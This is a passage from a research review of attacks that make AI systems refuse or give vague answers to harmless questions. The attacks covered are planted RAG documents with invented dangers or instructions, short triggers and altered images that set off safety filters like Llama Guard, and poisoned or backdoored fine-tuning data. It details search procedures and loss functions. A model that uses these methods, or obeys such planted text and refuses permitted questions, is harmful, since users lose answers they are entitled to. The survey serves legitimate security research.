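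The search's jamming rates were also similar whichever target sentence it used. On Llama 2 7B with Contriever, for example, they were 61% for missing information, 68% for harm and 67% for falsehood on the Wikipedia collection. This is consistent with the search mostly finding texts that confuse the model into not answering, but doesn't prove it.

The choice of defence depends on why the models refused. If they mostly replied that they lacked information, the blocker documents exploit a RAG system's instruction not to answer when unsure, and making the model less cautious about harm would not help.

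The LLM judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, also made some mistakes. The researchers checked more than a hundred responses by hand and agreed with it in over 90% of cases. In one case the model named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the baroque period. The judge did not count this as an answer, although a person would count it as a wrong one. Errors this frequent could shift a rate by several percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between 28% and 73% but not compared with transfer rates of a few percent.

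### Phantom and BadRAG

The two other attacks from 2024 block any question that contains a chosen word or concerns a chosen topic, so the attacker does not need to know the question's exact wording. But without a question to copy into his document, he needs to know the embedding model.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, also planted a single document. They assumed at first an attacker who has full access to the embedding model and the LLM, and who gets the file onto a victim's computer by email. Repeating the chosen word did not bring the document into the results, so they used the embedding model's internals to tune an opening string that did. A direct instruction to say "Sorry, I don't know" followed this string. The method can also add a tuned string to overcome the LLM's resistance, but for refusals the instruction alone was enough. The researchers believe this is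 because RAG systems already tend not to answer when uncertain.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested 25 questions about each of three brand names, three times each. With the document in place, the four small models refused between 67% and 100% of the questions, but they had often refused without it. Gemma 7B declined 57.3% of the questions about Spotify without the document and 66.7% with it. If all the earlier refusals recurred, the document blocked only about 22% of the questions the model would otherwise have answered. Vicuna 7B is a better demonstration, since its refusals on the same topic rose from 16% to 100%. Without access to the LLM, the researchers got refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 51% to 68% of the questions and from GPT-4 on 11% to 25%.

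In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who knows the embedding model but not the LLM, and who plants ten passages. The passages contained a false claim that the retrieved material was private, an early example of a fabricated risk context. For questions on the chosen topic, refusals rose from almost nothing to 72–75% on GPT-4, 83–87% on Llama 2 and 98–100% on Claude 3 Opus. Whether the passages were retrieved depended on the embedding model. A planted passage ranked first for at least 98% of questions on the topic with Contriever, but for only 14–23% with DPR.

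The results conflict with those of Shafran and colleagues in two places. Xue and colleagues report that a plain instruction caused refusals only 2.38% of the time, while instructions reached 90% in the jamming experiments. This is probably because their instruction told the model to ignore the documents but did not tell it to refuse, so a model that obeyed could answer from memory. The other conflict concerns the privacy claim, which Shafran and colleagues found completely ineffective in a single document. They argue that it works only if the planted passages make up most of what the model reads. If so, a BadRAG attacker must be able to fill most of the top results, and a site that limits each person to one review would stop him.

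### Whether safer models are easier to block

Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block, which they attribute to the models' caution about harmful answers. The scores come mainly from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score and was also the easiest to block.

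That comparison includes only three models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers left out the 13B models because the benchmark had scored compressed versions of them. With three models, the safest would also be the easiest to block one time in three by chance. Only Llama 2 and Vicuna were the same in the benchmark and the experiments. For Mistral, DecodingTrust scored Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a version with additional training, while the experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Additional training can change how often a model refuses, so the score may not apply to the model the researchers attacked.

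Other benchmarks give mixed support. SALAD-Bench ranks the two Llama 2 models as the safest, followed by Llama 3, Mistral and the two Vicuna models. This is close to the order in which the search blocked them, though the search ran on Llama 3.1, not Llama 3. Llama 2 7B again comes first on ALERT, but in some of SafetyBench's evaluations it ranks below Llama 2 13B and both Vicuna models. The agreement comes mostly from the Llama models being at one end of the list and Vicuna and Mistral at the other, and these families differ in much more than their caution.

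The untuned documents suggest a different explanation. Llama 2 7B stopped answering about a fifth of the questions when the planted document contained only a copy of the question, which gives safety training nothing harmful to react to. The model may be prone to responding that it lacks information, which would make it easy to block regardless of how it handles harmful content. A breakdown of refusals by stated reason could distinguish the two explanations.

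Phantom and BadRAG seem to disagree about how safety training affects refusals. Phantom attributes GPT-4's low refusal rate, compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, to its additional safety training, while BadRAG attributes Claude 3's high refusal rate to its stronger safety training. Both could be right, because the planted texts differ. Developers train models to distrust orders from strangers, which would protect GPT-4 against Phantom's instruction. They also train them to protect private information, which would make Claude 3 more responsive to BadRAG's false claim. If so, safety training makes a model harder to block with an instruction but easier to block with a fabricated risk. Testing this would require trying both kinds of text on versions of one model that differ only in their safety training, which none of the three groups did.

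## Later experiments that make a harmless question look dangerous

Most of the 2024 attacks either gave the model an order or confused it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to planted text that makes an answer look harmful, so that the model's safety training makes it refuse. The earliest texts still contained an instruction. Newer models often ignore such instructions, and filters can catch them. By 2026, researchers had found a way to leave the instruction out.

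### A harmful request inside the document

Chatbots generally refuse openly harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack named MutedRAG that exploits this by planting a document containing such a request. A model that finds the request among ordinary documents may ignore it and answer the user, so the attack surrounds it with a few words instructing the model to drop what came before and deal with the new request. If the model does so, it refuses the harmful request, and the user receives that refusal in response to a harmless question.

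MutedRAG is still a prompt injection, but its instruction does not mention refusing. The model only has to accept a change of subject, and its training then causes it to refuse.

The attacker can add documents but cannot query the LLM or see the rest of the collection. If he doesn't know the embedding model, he puts a copy of the question in front of the harmful request, as Shafran and colleagues did with their blocking text, and plants one document per question. If he has the embedding model, one document can cover several questions. He groups questions whose vectors lie close together, starts from the question at the centre of each group, and rewrites it to raise this score:

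score = similarity + α × naturalness

Similarity measures how close the document is, on average, to the questions in the group. Naturalness is an open LLM's rating of how ordinary the text reads, and α is the weight given to that rating.

Suo and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on thousands of questions from each of three collections, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They left out the questions that the clean system had not answered, which were 13% of those from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and 43% of those from HotpotQA. With one document per question, the jamming rate was 25% to 69% on Natural Questions, 25% to 65% on MS MARCO and 65% to 97% on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was the hardest to block on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, at about 25%.

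Documents that covered several questions saved effort but blocked fewer of the questions they targeted. On MS MARCO with Llama 2 7B, they blocked 34%, compared with 58% for documents that each targeted one question. Both kinds worked equally well when the model read them, but the published rates imply that the search step returned a multi-question document for only about 43% of the questions, compared with 81% for single-question documents.

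### An order in the form of a safety warning

The WDoS attack comes from *SafeRAG*, a set of security tests for RAG systems that Liang, Niu and colleagues published in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker inserts the question into a ready-made safety warning, which claims that the retrieved material is distorted and instructs the model to refuse. The attacker has to know the question but doesn't have to query the system or run his own model. Unlike MutedRAG, which changes the subject, WDoS stays on the subject of the question and gives the model a reason to follow the instruction.

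Li and colleagues ran WDoS on nine models released between 2024 and 2026. It blocked 82% to 99% of the questions in HotpotQA, 25% to 43% in Natural Questions and 9% to 21% in MS MARCO. Much of this difference comes from the search step. In the tests with GPT-5.2, the system retrieved the warning for every question in HotpotQA, but for only 36% in Natural Questions and 16% in MS MARCO. When GPT-5.2 received the warning, it failed to answer 88% of the time on HotpotQA, 69% on Natural Questions and 52% on MS MARCO. An attacker who rewrote the warning to match the question more closely might therefore block far more questions in Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

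Recent models are therefore still likely to follow an instruction in a document if it looks like a safety warning about the user's own question. The weakness of WDoS is that a filter trained to recognise prompt injection can catch the instruction before the model reads it.

### A danger without an instruction

Li and colleagues' own attack, TabooRAG, plants a document that describes a made-up risk but contains no instruction. One test question was who wrote Britney Spears's first hit. The planted document claims that harassers have been using the songwriter's name to pick their target and that official advice is not to repeat the name. The model then declines to name the songwriter, citing safety and harassment.

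The attacker develops each document on stand-ins for the real system. Li and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to write the documents, DeepSeek-V3.2 as the stand-in for the unknown LLM, and an embedding model from OpenAI as the stand-in for the unknown search step. The process has five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 writes four short mock documents about the question. Two contain an answer, which may be invented, and two cover the same subject without answering. They take the place of the honest documents, which the attacker cannot see.
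2. GPT-5.2 writes a candidate blocker document of about 100 words.
3. The stand-in embedding model ranks the candidate against the mock documents. The candidate passes if fewer than three of them score higher.
4. DeepSeek-V3.2 answers the question from all five documents, and a judge, again GPT-5.2, decides whether the response is a refusal.
5. If the candidate fails either check, GPT-5.2 receives the reason and tries again, up to 20 times. Questions that still fail get a second round.

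The document opens each paragraph by rewording the question and repeats the question's key terms so that it will be retrieved. It also links those terms to an invented danger, citing specific events or files and a recent date, so that the LLM will refuse to answer. It imitates an encyclopedia, a news report or a legal notice. Testing for retrieval before testing for refusal saves money, because ranking a document costs much less than having an LLM answer.

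Shafran and colleagues had found that GPT-4 sometimes declined to write blocking texts. Li and colleagues present the task to the writing model as a defence, telling it that the question is a dangerous one in disguise and that the document will protect people from the answer.

TabooRAG took an average of nine LLM calls and about 17,000 tokens to produce one blocker document, compared with 3,913 calls and 3.5 million tokens for the search method of Shafran and colleagues. The restaurant owner could hardly edit a review thousands of times, but could run TabooRAG at home and post the finished text once.

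### Three kinds of danger and a library of ideas

The writing model chooses among three broad categories of risk that developers commonly train models to avoid:

- **Physical harm.** For a question about which tea brands are safe, the document invents a contamination investigation and suggests that a list of safe brands could give false reassurance.
- **Social bias.** For a question about family life among Africans, it invents a discrimination case in which landlords and employers used such descriptions to judge applicants.
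- **Compliance risk.** This covers privacy, copyright, confidentiality and other legal limits. The songwriter's name is an example.

Which category works depends on the question. MS MARCO contains many how-to and medical questions, and the successful documents there relied more on claims of physical harm. HotpotQA has more questions about particular people and organisations, which suited claims about privacy and law.

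When a document succeeds on the stand-in, the attacker saves the idea behind it as a strategy, with a name and a one-sentence description. He stores it with a profile of the question that lists its topic, intent and a few general keywords. For a new question, the writing model receives the ten strategies with the most similar profiles and may reuse one or invent another. A strategy for hiding complaints about one restaurant would help the attacker hide complaints about the next.

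The library makes the attack much stronger. It raised the jamming rate for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions from 46.3% to 76.3% and cut the average number of attempts from 18.8 to 7.3. A fixed set of only 20 strategies achieved 74.1%, so the attacker doesn't need a large collection. Li and colleagues also gave a library built by GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA to five weaker writing models, which raised those models' jamming rates on Natural Questions by 8 to 14 points.

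### Success rates on newer models

Li and colleagues use the same measure as Shafran and colleagues, excluding questions the clean system did not answer and counting "I don't know" as a refusal. Suo and colleagues also exclude those questions and aim for either a refusal or "I don't know", so the percentages for MutedRAG, WDoS and TabooRAG measure roughly the same thing. The safest comparison is still the one Li and colleagues made with the same questions and the same judge.

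The table shows jamming rates in percent, averaged over five runs. "Search" is Shafran and colleagues' method, using a target sentence that cites possible harm. It is the only attack in the table that queried the system under attack while developing its documents. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Model | Search, NQ | MutedRAG, NQ | WDoS, NQ | TabooRAG, NQ | TabooRAG, MS MARCO | TabooRAG, HotpotQA |
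|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7 | 74.8 | 40.8 | 61.6 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.4 | 8.7 | 38.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.9 | 19.7 | 43.1 | 63.8 | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8 | 7.5 | 41.1 | 65.1 | 46.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.8 | 13.1 | 38.0 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.3 | 15.2 | 35.2 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.7 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 86.3 |
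| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6 | 11.4 | 35.0 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |

Because DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the stand-in, only the rates on the other eight models demonstrate transfer. TabooRAG blocked between 46.0% and 94.5% of the questions on those models.

The 94.5% for GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA is based on few questions. Li and colleagues drew 200 questions from each collection, but the published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 answered only about 65 of the HotpotQA questions before the attack, compared with about 108 for Natural Questions and 153 for MS MARCO. As with Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier experiments, the highest rate comes from a system that already left most questions unanswered.

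MutedRAG is much less effective on newer models. It blocked 74.8% of questions on Llama-3-8B but only 5.6% on GPT-5.2. Size is not the main reason, because it blocked only 8.7% on Ministral-3-8B, a newer model about the same size as Llama-3-8B. More likely, developers have since trained models not to let a document change the subject. The search method has also become less effective, though the drop is smaller.

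The next table separates the steps for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions. The last column shows the rate when Prompt-Guard, Meta's small classifier for detecting prompt injection, screened every new document before it entered the collection.

| Attack | Planted document retrieved (%) | Questions blocked (%) | Blocked after injection filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 96.3 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
| MutedRAG | 94.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
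| WDoS | 36.1 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| TabooRAG | 82.4 | 76.3 | 73.1 |

MutedRAG's document reached GPT-5.2 nearly every time, but the model answered the question anyway. TabooRAG's document reached the model less often, but when it did, GPT-5.2 refused more than nine times out of ten. The filter hardly affected TabooRAG because its document contained no instruction to detect. TabooRAG had the highest rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and collection before filtering, and in all 27 after filtering.

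GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the responses and was one of the targets, which might raise doubts about the rates. People checked 17,300 of the verdicts on TabooRAG and found about 0.5% of them wrong. The attack also worked when Qwen3-32B wrote the documents, though the rate for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions then fell to 60.2%.

GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risk. TabooRAG can therefore block ordinary questions as well as those a cautious model might have refused without provocation.

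### Whether these are safety refusals

Shafran and colleagues left open whether their documents caused safety refusals or merely confused the models. Li and colleagues tested this on 212 attacked responses that consisted of "I don't know", a reply the system's prompt had suggested. When they removed that suggestion and asked again with the same documents, the model refused explicitly in 206 cases. This suggests that the models had been declining to answer and had used the prompt's wording to do so. However, the result depends on what counts as an explicit refusal, and the judge used for the success rates doesn't distinguish between declining to answer and being unable to.

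The researchers also tested whether TabooRAG's single planted document works by pushing honest documents out of the top five. They added every document known to contain the answer to what the model read, and the refusal rate for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions barely changed, at 77.8%. In the same test, the rate for a version of *PoisonedRAG* they had adapted to cause refusals with five planted documents fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, because that attack had worked mostly by crowding out the answer.

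A system prompt that stresses safety raised the jamming rate on four models and lowered it on the other five. The largest increase was on Llama-3-8B, from 61.6% to 81.0%. An operator cannot assume that a more cautious prompt makes this attack easier or harder.

### Vague answers instead of refusals

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that she has no answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe DEJA, an attack meant to produce responses that sound helpful but leave the question unanswered. They call these responses soft failures. Soft failures are not strictly refusals, because the model does not decline the task, but the user still gets no answer. Zhang and colleagues presented the attack at the ACL conference in July 2026.

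In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The clean system names Bass Lake in California. The planted document claims that an invented archival body has found conflicting records. After reading it, the model replies that some references indicate Bass Lake while others mention Huntington Lake or Lake Arrowhead, and it recommends consulting several sources.

A DEJA document consists of a copy of the question, a passage that introduces the subject and hints at some difficulty, and a passage that gives the model grounds for being vague. An LLM picks the grounds from six types:

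- sources contradict each other
- the matter is one of opinion
- a procedure restricts the information
- the answer depends on many unstated factors
- the records are incomplete or out of date
- the answer depends on the user's circumstances

Only the procedural restriction resembles TabooRAG's invented rules. The other five make the answer look uncertain, not dangerous.

The attacker can plant one document per question, query the system and read its responses. He starts with several versions of the last passage, has an LLM score the response each one produces, and keeps the best three. The same LLM then revises them, merges them or tries a new approach, for up to ten rounds. The attack took three to five rounds per question on average, with five to ten versions per round, so the attacker needs a few dozen responses instead of the thousands the search method requires.

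### How the usefulness score works

Zhang and colleagues guide this process by having GPT-4.1 mini rate each response from 1 to 5 on whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much of its information is new. They could not guide it by checking for refusals, because a refusal would be a failure for them.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Solves the problem precisely |
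| 4.0–4.9 | Answers well but with some padding |
| 3.6–3.9 | Relevant, but lacks important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Fluent and on topic, but commits to nothing (soft failure) |
| 1.0–1.9 | Refuses or reports too little information |

The attack aims for a score of 3.0. If a response scores u, its distance from the target is

D = |u − 3.0|, multiplied by 1.5 if u is above 3.5

and the version of the document that produced it gets the fitness

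F = 1 / (D + 0.01)

A response that scores 2.8, like the one about the film, has a fitness of about 4.8. A refusal-like response that scores 2.0 has a fitness of about 0.99, while a useful one that scores 4.0 has a fitness of about 0.66. Both are equally far from 3.0, but the attack penalises the useful one more heavily because a possible refusal serves its purpose better than a good answer.

In DEJA's experiments, an attack succeeds if the answer scores between 2.0 and 3.5 on a question where the clean system scored at least 4.0. A plain "I don't know" therefore counts as a failure in these experiments but as a success in TabooRAG's, so success rates of 90% for DEJA and 70% for TabooRAG do not show that DEJA is the stronger attack. DEJA's comparisons with older attacks also do not show how well those attacks cause refusals, because Zhang and colleagues adapted them to produce vague answers.

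The DEJA experiments used up to 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, a collection of financial questions. With the embedding model GTR-base, DEJA produced vague answers to between 80% and 98% of the questions on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Outright refusals stayed below 15%. Some newer small models gave vague answers less often. On HotpotQA, the rates of vague answers were 79% for Llama-3-8B, 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 41% for Qwen3-4B.

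The rates also depend on the judge. In a separate test on Natural Questions, GPT-4.1 mini counted 90.9% of the responses as soft failures, while the larger GPT-4.1 counted 80.8%. GPT-4.1 mini had also guided the development of the documents, so they may be partly fitted to how it judges responses. However, four graduate students who scored 50 responses from each collection found success rates within three percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's.

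The rounds of revision improve the attack only modestly. On HotpotQA with Llama 2 7B, a document that an LLM wrote in a single attempt succeeded on 73% of the questions, compared with 81% for the full method, a difference of six out of 78 usable questions. An attacker who cannot query the system could therefore still do considerable damage with one upload.

### Why vagueness may escape notice

An operator can look for provoked refusals by searching the logs for refusal phrases or running a classifier over the responses. Zhang and colleagues ran such a classifier on DEJA's responses, and it found almost no refusals. The operator would instead need to measure whether answers are useful, which is harder and more expensive.

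The user also has little reason to be suspicious. If a visitor to a review site were told that opinions on the restaurant's service vary and that the accounts are hard to reconcile, she would probably take this for an honest summary and might not realise that she had missed an answer.

Unlike most refusals, a vague answer has the weakness of making claims that someone can check. In the film example, a user could find out that the archival body does not exist. DEJA thus loses some of the stealth that Shafran and colleagues saw in refusals, but fewer people will question its responses. It is unclear whether this trade-off favors the attacker, because the students in the study scored the usefulness of responses, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users notice anything wrong.

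### Whether models share refusal criteria

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on so many models to what they call alignment homogeneity. Developers train their models to avoid overlapping categories of risk, so a document that makes one model refuse should make others refuse too. If this is right, using several different models would offer little protection.

The documents work on models other than the one they were developed on. Li and colleagues repeated the attack on Natural Questions with each of the nine models as the stand-in. The resulting documents blocked between 42% and 85% of the questions on the other eight models, whereas those of Shafran and colleagues had never exceeded 19% on a different model. On GPT-5.2, documents developed against the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of the questions, but those developed against Gemma-3-12B blocked only 61.1%, so any overlap in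 the models' criteria is partial.

Li and colleagues then compared the models question by question. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more than their overall rates would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.25, well above chance. They also used a document's results on other developers' models to predict whether it would block a given model. Given one blocked and one unblocked question, this method identified the blocked one about 80% of the time. The agreement persisted when they left out the stand-in, kept only one model per developer, allowed for the words the documents used, or considered only documents that the search step had returned.

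These tests show that some documents work on many models and others on few, but not why. All nine models read the same planted document next to the same honest ones. If one planted document is more convincing than another, or the honest documents happen to be weak, the models will tend to agree whether or not they share ideas about harm. Li and colleagues also found that a similar mix of the three risk categories succeeded on different models. This adds little evidence of shared ideas, because the model that wrote the planted documents chose the category to suit the question, and all nine models were tested on the same questions.

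To get closer to the cause of the refusals, Li and colleagues compared the internal activity of each of five open models on prompts it refused with its activity on prompts it answered. The difference gives a direction that indicates how close the model is to refusing. On Llama-3-8B, MutedRAG and WDoS moved many questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts, or past it. On newer models, those two attacks mostly left the questions on the harmless side, while TabooRAG pushed a substantial share across the boundary on all five models. This supports the claim that TabooRAG causes safety refusals. The measurements do not compare the models' criteria for refusing, since each model has its own direction.

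The models may instead all tend to accept official-looking text as true. TabooRAG's documents contain no instruction to the model, but those in the published examples describe an authority advising against giving the answer. In the songwriter case, the model wrote that it was "adhering to advisories". Such a document is close to an instruction, but it attributes the rule to someone else and presents it as a fact. The system's prompt also tells the model to answer from the documents, which encourages it to accept their claims.

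DEJA's results make this alternative more plausible. Most of its strategies involve no harm, yet its documents also transfer between models. Those developed on Llama 2 7B produced vague answers to 67% of the questions on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to hedge when sources conflict, but a model could hedge simply because it accepted the sources as accurate. High transfer rates are therefore consistent with shared refusal criteria but do not specifically support them. Testing a model with hardly any safety training could help distinguish the two explanations. If models share criteria for harm, it should ignore the invented danger and name the songwriter. If they all tend to accept official-looking text, it should be nearly as easy to block as GPT-5.2.

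## Experiments on safety filters and training data

The attacks on RAG systems put text among the documents a model reads. An attacker can also target the safety filter in front of the model or add refusals to the model's training data. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried both the filter attack and the training-data attack. In their best-known result, about 30 characters of added text made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests. The attacker in that experiment knew the filter's parameters and could already edit the victim's requests.

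### The filter as a yes-or-no classifier

Llama Guard 3 reads a whole request and replies "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category of harm if there is one. Zhang and colleagues write the filter as a function f, which gives 1 for a request it classes as unsafe and 0 for one it lets through. A request m consists of the user's own prompt m_u and the template m_t that the user's software adds to it:

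m = m_u ⊕ m_t

The symbol ⊕ means that the software joins the two texts. The attacker replaces the template with an altered version, g(m_t). For every prompt m_u in a set of harmless prompts, he wants both of these to hold:

f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0

f(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1

The first line excludes prompts that the filter would have blocked anyway, much as Shafran and colleagues excluded questions that the clean system did not answer. The second line requires the same altered template to work on every prompt because the attacker doesn't know what the user will type.

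An openly harmful sentence in the template would set off most filters, but a user who opened the configuration file would notice it. The attacker therefore wants short text that still sets off the filters but doesn't read as a harmful request.

### The search for a short text

The search starts from an openly harmful request and wears it down. The attacker tries a collection of harmful requests on the filter and picks the most effective one. In each round he then makes 24 variants by replacing a token and eight by deleting one. The filter's gradients, which he can calculate because he has its parameters, indicate which replacements make the verdict "unsafe" more likely. He discards variants that block too few of a dozen harmless test prompts (the cut-off is 60%) and continues with the variant a that has the lowest loss:

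loss(a) = E(a) + 0.0001 × length(a)² + 0.1 × similarity(a, starting text)

E(a) is the average cross-entropy over the test prompts, which is low when the filter is likely to answer "unsafe". The other two terms penalise long texts and texts that still resemble the original harmful request. A 180-character text adds 3.24 to the loss, and a 40-character text adds 0.16. An existing search method from the jailbreak literature produced texts averaging 179 characters against Llama Guard 3, and the new search reduced the average to 40.

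In one published run, the search reduced a request for help with a bombing to six words and word fragments over 50 rounds. When this text was added to the end of a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments, Llama Guard 3 classed the puzzle as child exploitation. One of the six words still named a sexual crime. Somebody skimming a long template might miss the text, but anyone who read the line would see that it was out of place. Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter search that excluded a list of toxic words. Its texts were longer, averaging 49 characters, but still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of requests.

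### Position, length and knowledge of the filter

The next table gives the percentage of harmless requests blocked when the search had to find a single text that worked across general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The search could use any characters. Vicuna and the two GPT models are chatbots, so their rates count their own refusals.

| Target | Filter's or model's parameters | Text at the end | Text at the start | Random position |
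|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | known | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | known | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | known | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | known | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | unknown | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | unknown | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

The 30-character figure comes from a search limited to English words. The text it found made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests when added at the end. Inserting the text at a random position weakened the attack on every target. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger than the first, most clearly when the text was not at the end. Developers had presumably worked on catching more harmful requests without testing for this kind of false alarm.

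The attack also worked better on short prompts. The filter flagged general questions, which usually had fewer than 300 characters, more often than logic and programming tasks, which often had more than 1,000. This is probably because the attack text, at about 30 characters, makes up a tenth of a short request but only a small part of a long one.

Without the parameters, the attacker replaces words at random, deletes them or swaps the two halves of the text, and keeps the changes that block more test prompts. Each round produces 30 variants, each tested on 20 prompts, so a round can take 600 requests. A provider might notice that many rejected requests from one account. In these experiments, the replacement words came from a list of words that had often appeared in the searches with known parameters, which gave the attacker some help.

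An attacker could instead develop the text on a filter he can download and hope that it transfers. Texts developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, Vicuna 54.8% and the first Llama Guard 27.8%, but GPT-4o only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons about the request. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o normally answers without writing out its reasoning first. It may just be better at ignoring a meaningless fragment. Filters that write an analysis before each verdict would better test whether reasoning explains the resistance. Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can also slow such filters down instead of making them refuse.

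### Who can edit a template

All these rates are for an attacker who has already broken in or deceived the victim. Zhang and colleagues describe how a break-in might happen with AnythingLLM, a program for building LLM applications. Its users can edit templates on a settings page or in local files. A public database of software flaws listed 46 for the program, most involving unauthorised access to files. In their example, a user has built a tool with it that sends mathematics problems to a server running Llama 3 behind Llama Guard 3. An intruder who adds the text to the template stops almost all of the tool's work, while the server and the program appear to run normally.

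An attacker would need less access to target an agent that appends files to its own requests, because supplying a file would be enough. But the attacker would have little control over where the text ended up or how much other text surrounded it. Both factors reduce the success rate, so the 97% figure does not apply to this case.

### Images that set off a filter

Outsiders can provoke refusals more easily from filters that check pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who posts slightly altered photographs of ordinary scenes on image-sharing sites. When a user downloads one and uploads it to an editing service with a harmless request, the service's filter blocks the request. The attacker never accesses the user's software and doesn't know what the user will ask for.

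He may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8 or 16 steps. Within this limit, he adjusts the picture so that the filter's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into vectors, gives it a vector close to those of many unsafe pictures. The measure he minimises is

L = −log( average of exp( cos(z, z_j) / τ ) )

Here z is the vector of the altered picture, z_j is the vector of an unsafe picture, and τ controls how much the closest unsafe pictures dominate the average. A second term checks that the filter answers "unsafe" for a few sample requests. Using many unsafe pictures helps the attack work with requests the attacker did not foresee. The success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision was 38% with one unsafe picture and 85% with 100.

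Shi and colleagues tested four filters with realistic requests not used in the tuning. The altered pictures set off the filters 76% to 86% of the time at the limit of 16 steps, and 70% to 81% of the time at 8 steps. Saving the pictures as compressed JPEG files, as many websites do, reduced the rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision only from 78% to 71%. The attacker could also choose the false label, and got the filter to classify harmless photographs as violent crimes or sex-related crimes about 80% of the time. Users could lose their accounts if the service acts on such labels.

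The attacker needs the filter's parameters, so the filter must be one he can download. He also has to know which filter a service uses, because the pictures succeeded only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on a filter other than the one he tuned them for. He can't choose his victims, because he has to wait for somebody to pick up the picture.

Unaltered pictures set off the filters at most 0.4% of the time in these tests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this low rate follows from the design, since Shi and colleagues used only pictures that a filter had already passed and replaced any request that caused a false alarm. The comparison still fairly tests the effect of the alterations, but it does not show that filters rarely err without an attack. Qwen3Guard, the best-balanced text filter in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025),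 blocked 9% of benign prompts.

### Teaching a model to refuse

At least in its plain version, poisoning requires no change to the user's requests. Zhang and colleagues wrote ten training examples, each pairing a harmless request with a short apology declining it, and submitted them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless test requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

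The backdoor version used 20 examples. Some contained a trigger, a polite, unremarkable sentence like those in many templates, and showed a refusal. The rest showed a normal answer. With the trigger at the start of the request, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

The claim that 20 examples can make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of all requests comes from the 77.8% figure, which applies only to requests that contain the trigger. The attacker has to plant that trigger separately. The published results do not include the refusal rate without the trigger, so they do not show whether the backdoor stays hidden. They also do not establish that a backdoor works better than plain poisoning, because the backdoored models were trained on twice as many examples. But if the 20 examples were ten pairs, each with one refusal, both training sets contained the same number of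 refusals.

The poisoned examples apparently made up the whole fine-tuning set. This matches a case where a customer hands his data to a dishonest fine-tuning service, but not one where an attacker slips a few examples into a large collection. The poor results on GPT-4o suggest that a handful of examples may not be enough to poison newer models.

### Small shares of a large training set

Shu and colleagues introduced a data-poisoning attack called AutoPoison in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). They took 52,000 harmless instructions and answers and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers (520 to 5,200) with refusals. To generate each refusal, they sent the instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo with an added line asking it to explain why it could not answer. They then deleted the added line, so each poisoned example contained only an ordinary instruction and a fluent refusal.

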